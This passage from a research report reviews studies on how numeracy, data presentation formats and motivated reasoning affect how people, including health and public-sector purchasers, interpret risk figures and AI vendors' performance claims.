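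Pictures do not always help less numerate people more than others. Bar graphs helped people with high and low numeracy about equally in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, and so did an icon array in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*. The type of picture also matters. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs than from icon arrays. People also vary in how well they read graphs, which is a separate skill from numeracy.

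These results suggest that clearer formats help both groups, and that less numerate buyers do worse than more numerate ones when the format leaves them a calculation to do. The fraud tool's seller could tell the town that the tool flagged 90 fraudulent invoices and 495 legitimate ones, or that 90 of the 585 flagged invoices were fraudulent. With the second version, the officer doesn't have to do the addition, which is the step where Chapman and Liu's students went wrong. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication* lists doing the maths for the reader as one strategy for making numbers easier to use.

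### Telling people what the numbers mean

Even with the arithmetic done, a buyer may not know whether the result is good. Gleaves and Broniatowski tested a remedy based on the theory that people reason more with the gist of a number than with its exact value. Their 205 participants used Information Tracer, a tool that reports how a web link has spread on social media, to judge whether a link belonged to a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone read how the tool calculates its figures. Some also read an explanation headed "The Bottom Line", which said, for example, that a link with a high score for spreading across platforms might be part of a campaign, and that most links score 1 or lower.

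Each participant then rated one of three links from −3 to 3, where higher numbers meant stronger agreement that the link was part of a campaign. According to the tool's figures, one link was clearly coordinated, one was clearly not and one was doubtful. People rated the coordinated link about 1 point higher than the uncoordinated one without the explanation, and 2 points higher with it.

The explanation did not help people recognise the doubtful link. Average ratings of the doubtful link and the clearly coordinated one were 0.15 points apart in both groups, and people who read the explanation tended to rate both links as more suspicious. A bottom line may therefore help buyers tell a good system from a bad one, but also lead them to judge a borderline system as simply good or bad.

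The group without the explanation also wasn't told which values should make them suspicious, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from expressing the gist and how much from that extra information. The distinction matters little for a buyer. The city privacy specialist who could not tell whether an R-squared was good, for example, needed both the gist and guidance on which values were suspicious.

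A more serious problem is that whoever writes the bottom line may want buyers to reach a particular conclusion. The researchers had no stake in how participants rated a link, but a chatbot's seller wants the town to conclude that 90% is excellent.

### Numerate people who defend what they already think

People can also use their skill with numbers to support a conclusion they have already reached. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) describes an influential experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, published in 2017. Participants read invented data about whether banning concealed handguns affects crime. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Cities with a ban did better, since crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of those without. A hasty reader who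 only compares 223 with 107 would blame the ban.

More numerate participants were more likely to interpret the data correctly when it supported their politics, but they did no better than less numerate participants when it contradicted their politics. When the same numbers were about a skin cream, more numerate participants did better whatever their politics. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their numeracy selectively to protect their beliefs, an effect known as motivated numeracy.

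Later studies have had mixed results. Some found the effect on other political topics and in other countries, some found that numerate people were less biased, and a large replication had inconsistent results. Yu and Opfer repeated the experiment with 1,000 US adults. They found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by party and ideology, but they did when they grouped people by their earlier opinion on the issue. They registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 participants, so their choice of analysis carries less weight than one made in advance.

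The clearer result was that people gave 75% more correct answers when the data appeared on number lines, with the two groups drawn to the same length, than when it appeared in a table. About half of all answers were right, so this implies roughly 64% with number lines and 36% with tables. The table score is worse than the 50% expected from guessing because people reading the table tend to compare the wrong numbers. Number lines helped whether or not the data suited the reader's opinion.

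Motivated numeracy might be weaker among buyers, because a council chatbot has little to do with most people's political loyalties. But an officer who has spent a year arguing for a chatbot has a prior opinion about it, and prior opinion was the measure on which Yu and Opfer found the bias. If the effect extends to purchasing, a numerate officer would notice a flaw in an unfavourable test more readily than the same flaw in a favourable one.

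### Knowing about AI

Gleaves and Broniatowski asked people about their experience of data science and whether they used AI techniques at work. Those who reported more experience rated their own mathematical ability higher, but they scored lower on the numeracy test and copied figures from the tool's screen less accurately. Reported experience had a strong negative correlation (−0.56) with both test scores and copying accuracy.

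Careless answers could explain this result, so it doesn't show that data science makes people worse at maths. Participants were paid per task, and anyone who rushed through the survey agreeing with everything would have reported a lot of experience and got the maths wrong. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, but a few dozen careless participants could have remained and produced the pattern. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to accept a claim of AI experience at face value.

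The AI quiz in the warning experiment and the interviews about leaderboards suggested that people who know about AI tend to be warier of it. But some of the computer scientists interviewed could not interpret benchmark scores, so knowledge may make buyers more suspicious of a score without making them better able to interpret it.

### People who buy for an organisation

The most direct evidence on professional purchasers comes from English health authorities, the bodies that decided which services to pay for. In a 1995 study, Fahey and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 authorities in the Anglia and Oxford region. It asked how willing they were to fund a breast screening programme and a rehabilitation programme for heart patients. For each programme, it presented the same trial results in four ways: the relative reduction in risk, the absolute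 reduction, the proportion of patients who avoided the bad outcome, and the number needed to treat.

The members were significantly more willing to fund both programmes when shown the relative reduction than when shown any of the other three descriptions. The difference was greater for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues give figures for breast screening (not necessarily those in the questionnaire) that show why. Screening cuts deaths from breast cancer from 4 in 1,000 women to 3 in 1,000. A purchaser could read that as a 25% reduction, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, a rise from 99.6% to 99.7% in the share of women who don't die of it, or one death prevented for every 1,000 women screened. The rarer the outcome, the wider the gap between the first description and the rest. Serious failures of a good chatbot are also rare, so a relative figure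 should make an improved version look better than the other descriptions would.

The members answered a questionnaire and spent no money, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real budget. But unlike the participants in most experiments on risk information, they were people who made such decisions.

Doctors react similarly when they imagine being the patient. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug to halve their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years. Only 18% would take one to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which also halves the risk. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the first question left out the starting risk.

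Professional experience does not reliably help people interpret alarms either. Chapman and Liu describe a British study in which obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions worked out what a positive prenatal test meant. Only the obstetricians did better when the statistics were given as natural frequencies, even though midwives also work with pregnant women. Chapman and Liu suggest that the obstetricians were more numerate. In a study by Hoffrage and colleagues, business executives seemed to gain less from natural frequencies than business students did.

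Training may do more than experience. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment in which brief instruction with diagrams of natural frequencies made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent, meaning more consistent with one another. Coherence is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

Purchasers also have to look at the evidence before its format can matter. For the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Better Information Better Outcomes*, researchers interviewed health care purchasers in the United Kingdom and the United States about studies of which treatments work. The purchasers valued this research, but few used it when buying services, and those who did tended to use it only occasionally. Riera, Latorraca and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, found 78 strategies for explaining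 research to health managers or the public. Those that seemed to help included natural frequencies and absolute differences, but the review did not assess the quality of the underlying studies.

### Whether a committee does better than one officer

Health authorities and councils often decide in groups, whereas Fahey's respondents answered a questionnaire. A group could catch an error that most of its members would miss. The 13 authorities averaged 14 members each. If 1 member in 20 would notice that the four descriptions gave the same results, a board of 14 would have about an even chance of including at least one such person, who would still have to convince the others.

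Adding up separate scores is a weaker safeguard. In the US city where ten employees scored each proposal, one person's unusual mistake would have had little effect on the total. But if a seller's wording raises everyone's score by a point, the average is a point too high however many people score the proposal. Groups help most when members see different evidence or read the same evidence differently, which is less likely when they all work from the seller's summary.

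Officers may also behave differently if they know they will have to defend a purchase in public. They might check the figures more carefully, or choose the top-ranked system because nobody could blame them for it. The questionnaires for health authority members and doctors don't help to decide between these possibilities, because the respondents had no purchase to defend.

### How much of this applies to AI buyers

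Researchers have mainly used interviews to study the people who choose AI for public bodies, for example in US cities and in Amsterdam. These interviews can't show whether more numerate or more experienced officials make better choices, because nobody tested the officials' numeracy or compared their choices with a right answer.

The experiments on AI have mostly tested people other than buyers, including online workers, students and members of the public. The compliance experts who tried the one-page impact cards are perhaps the most like purchasing staff, but their task did not include estimating an error rate.

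The best guess about AI buyers therefore has to come from health purchasers, who also spend other people's money on the basis of trials run by someone else. Researchers could cheaply repeat Fahey's questionnaire with council officers, using one set of chatbot results in four wordings, and add the 11 numeracy questions and a short AI quiz. They could then see whether officers who scored well on either test were less likely to favour the relative figure.
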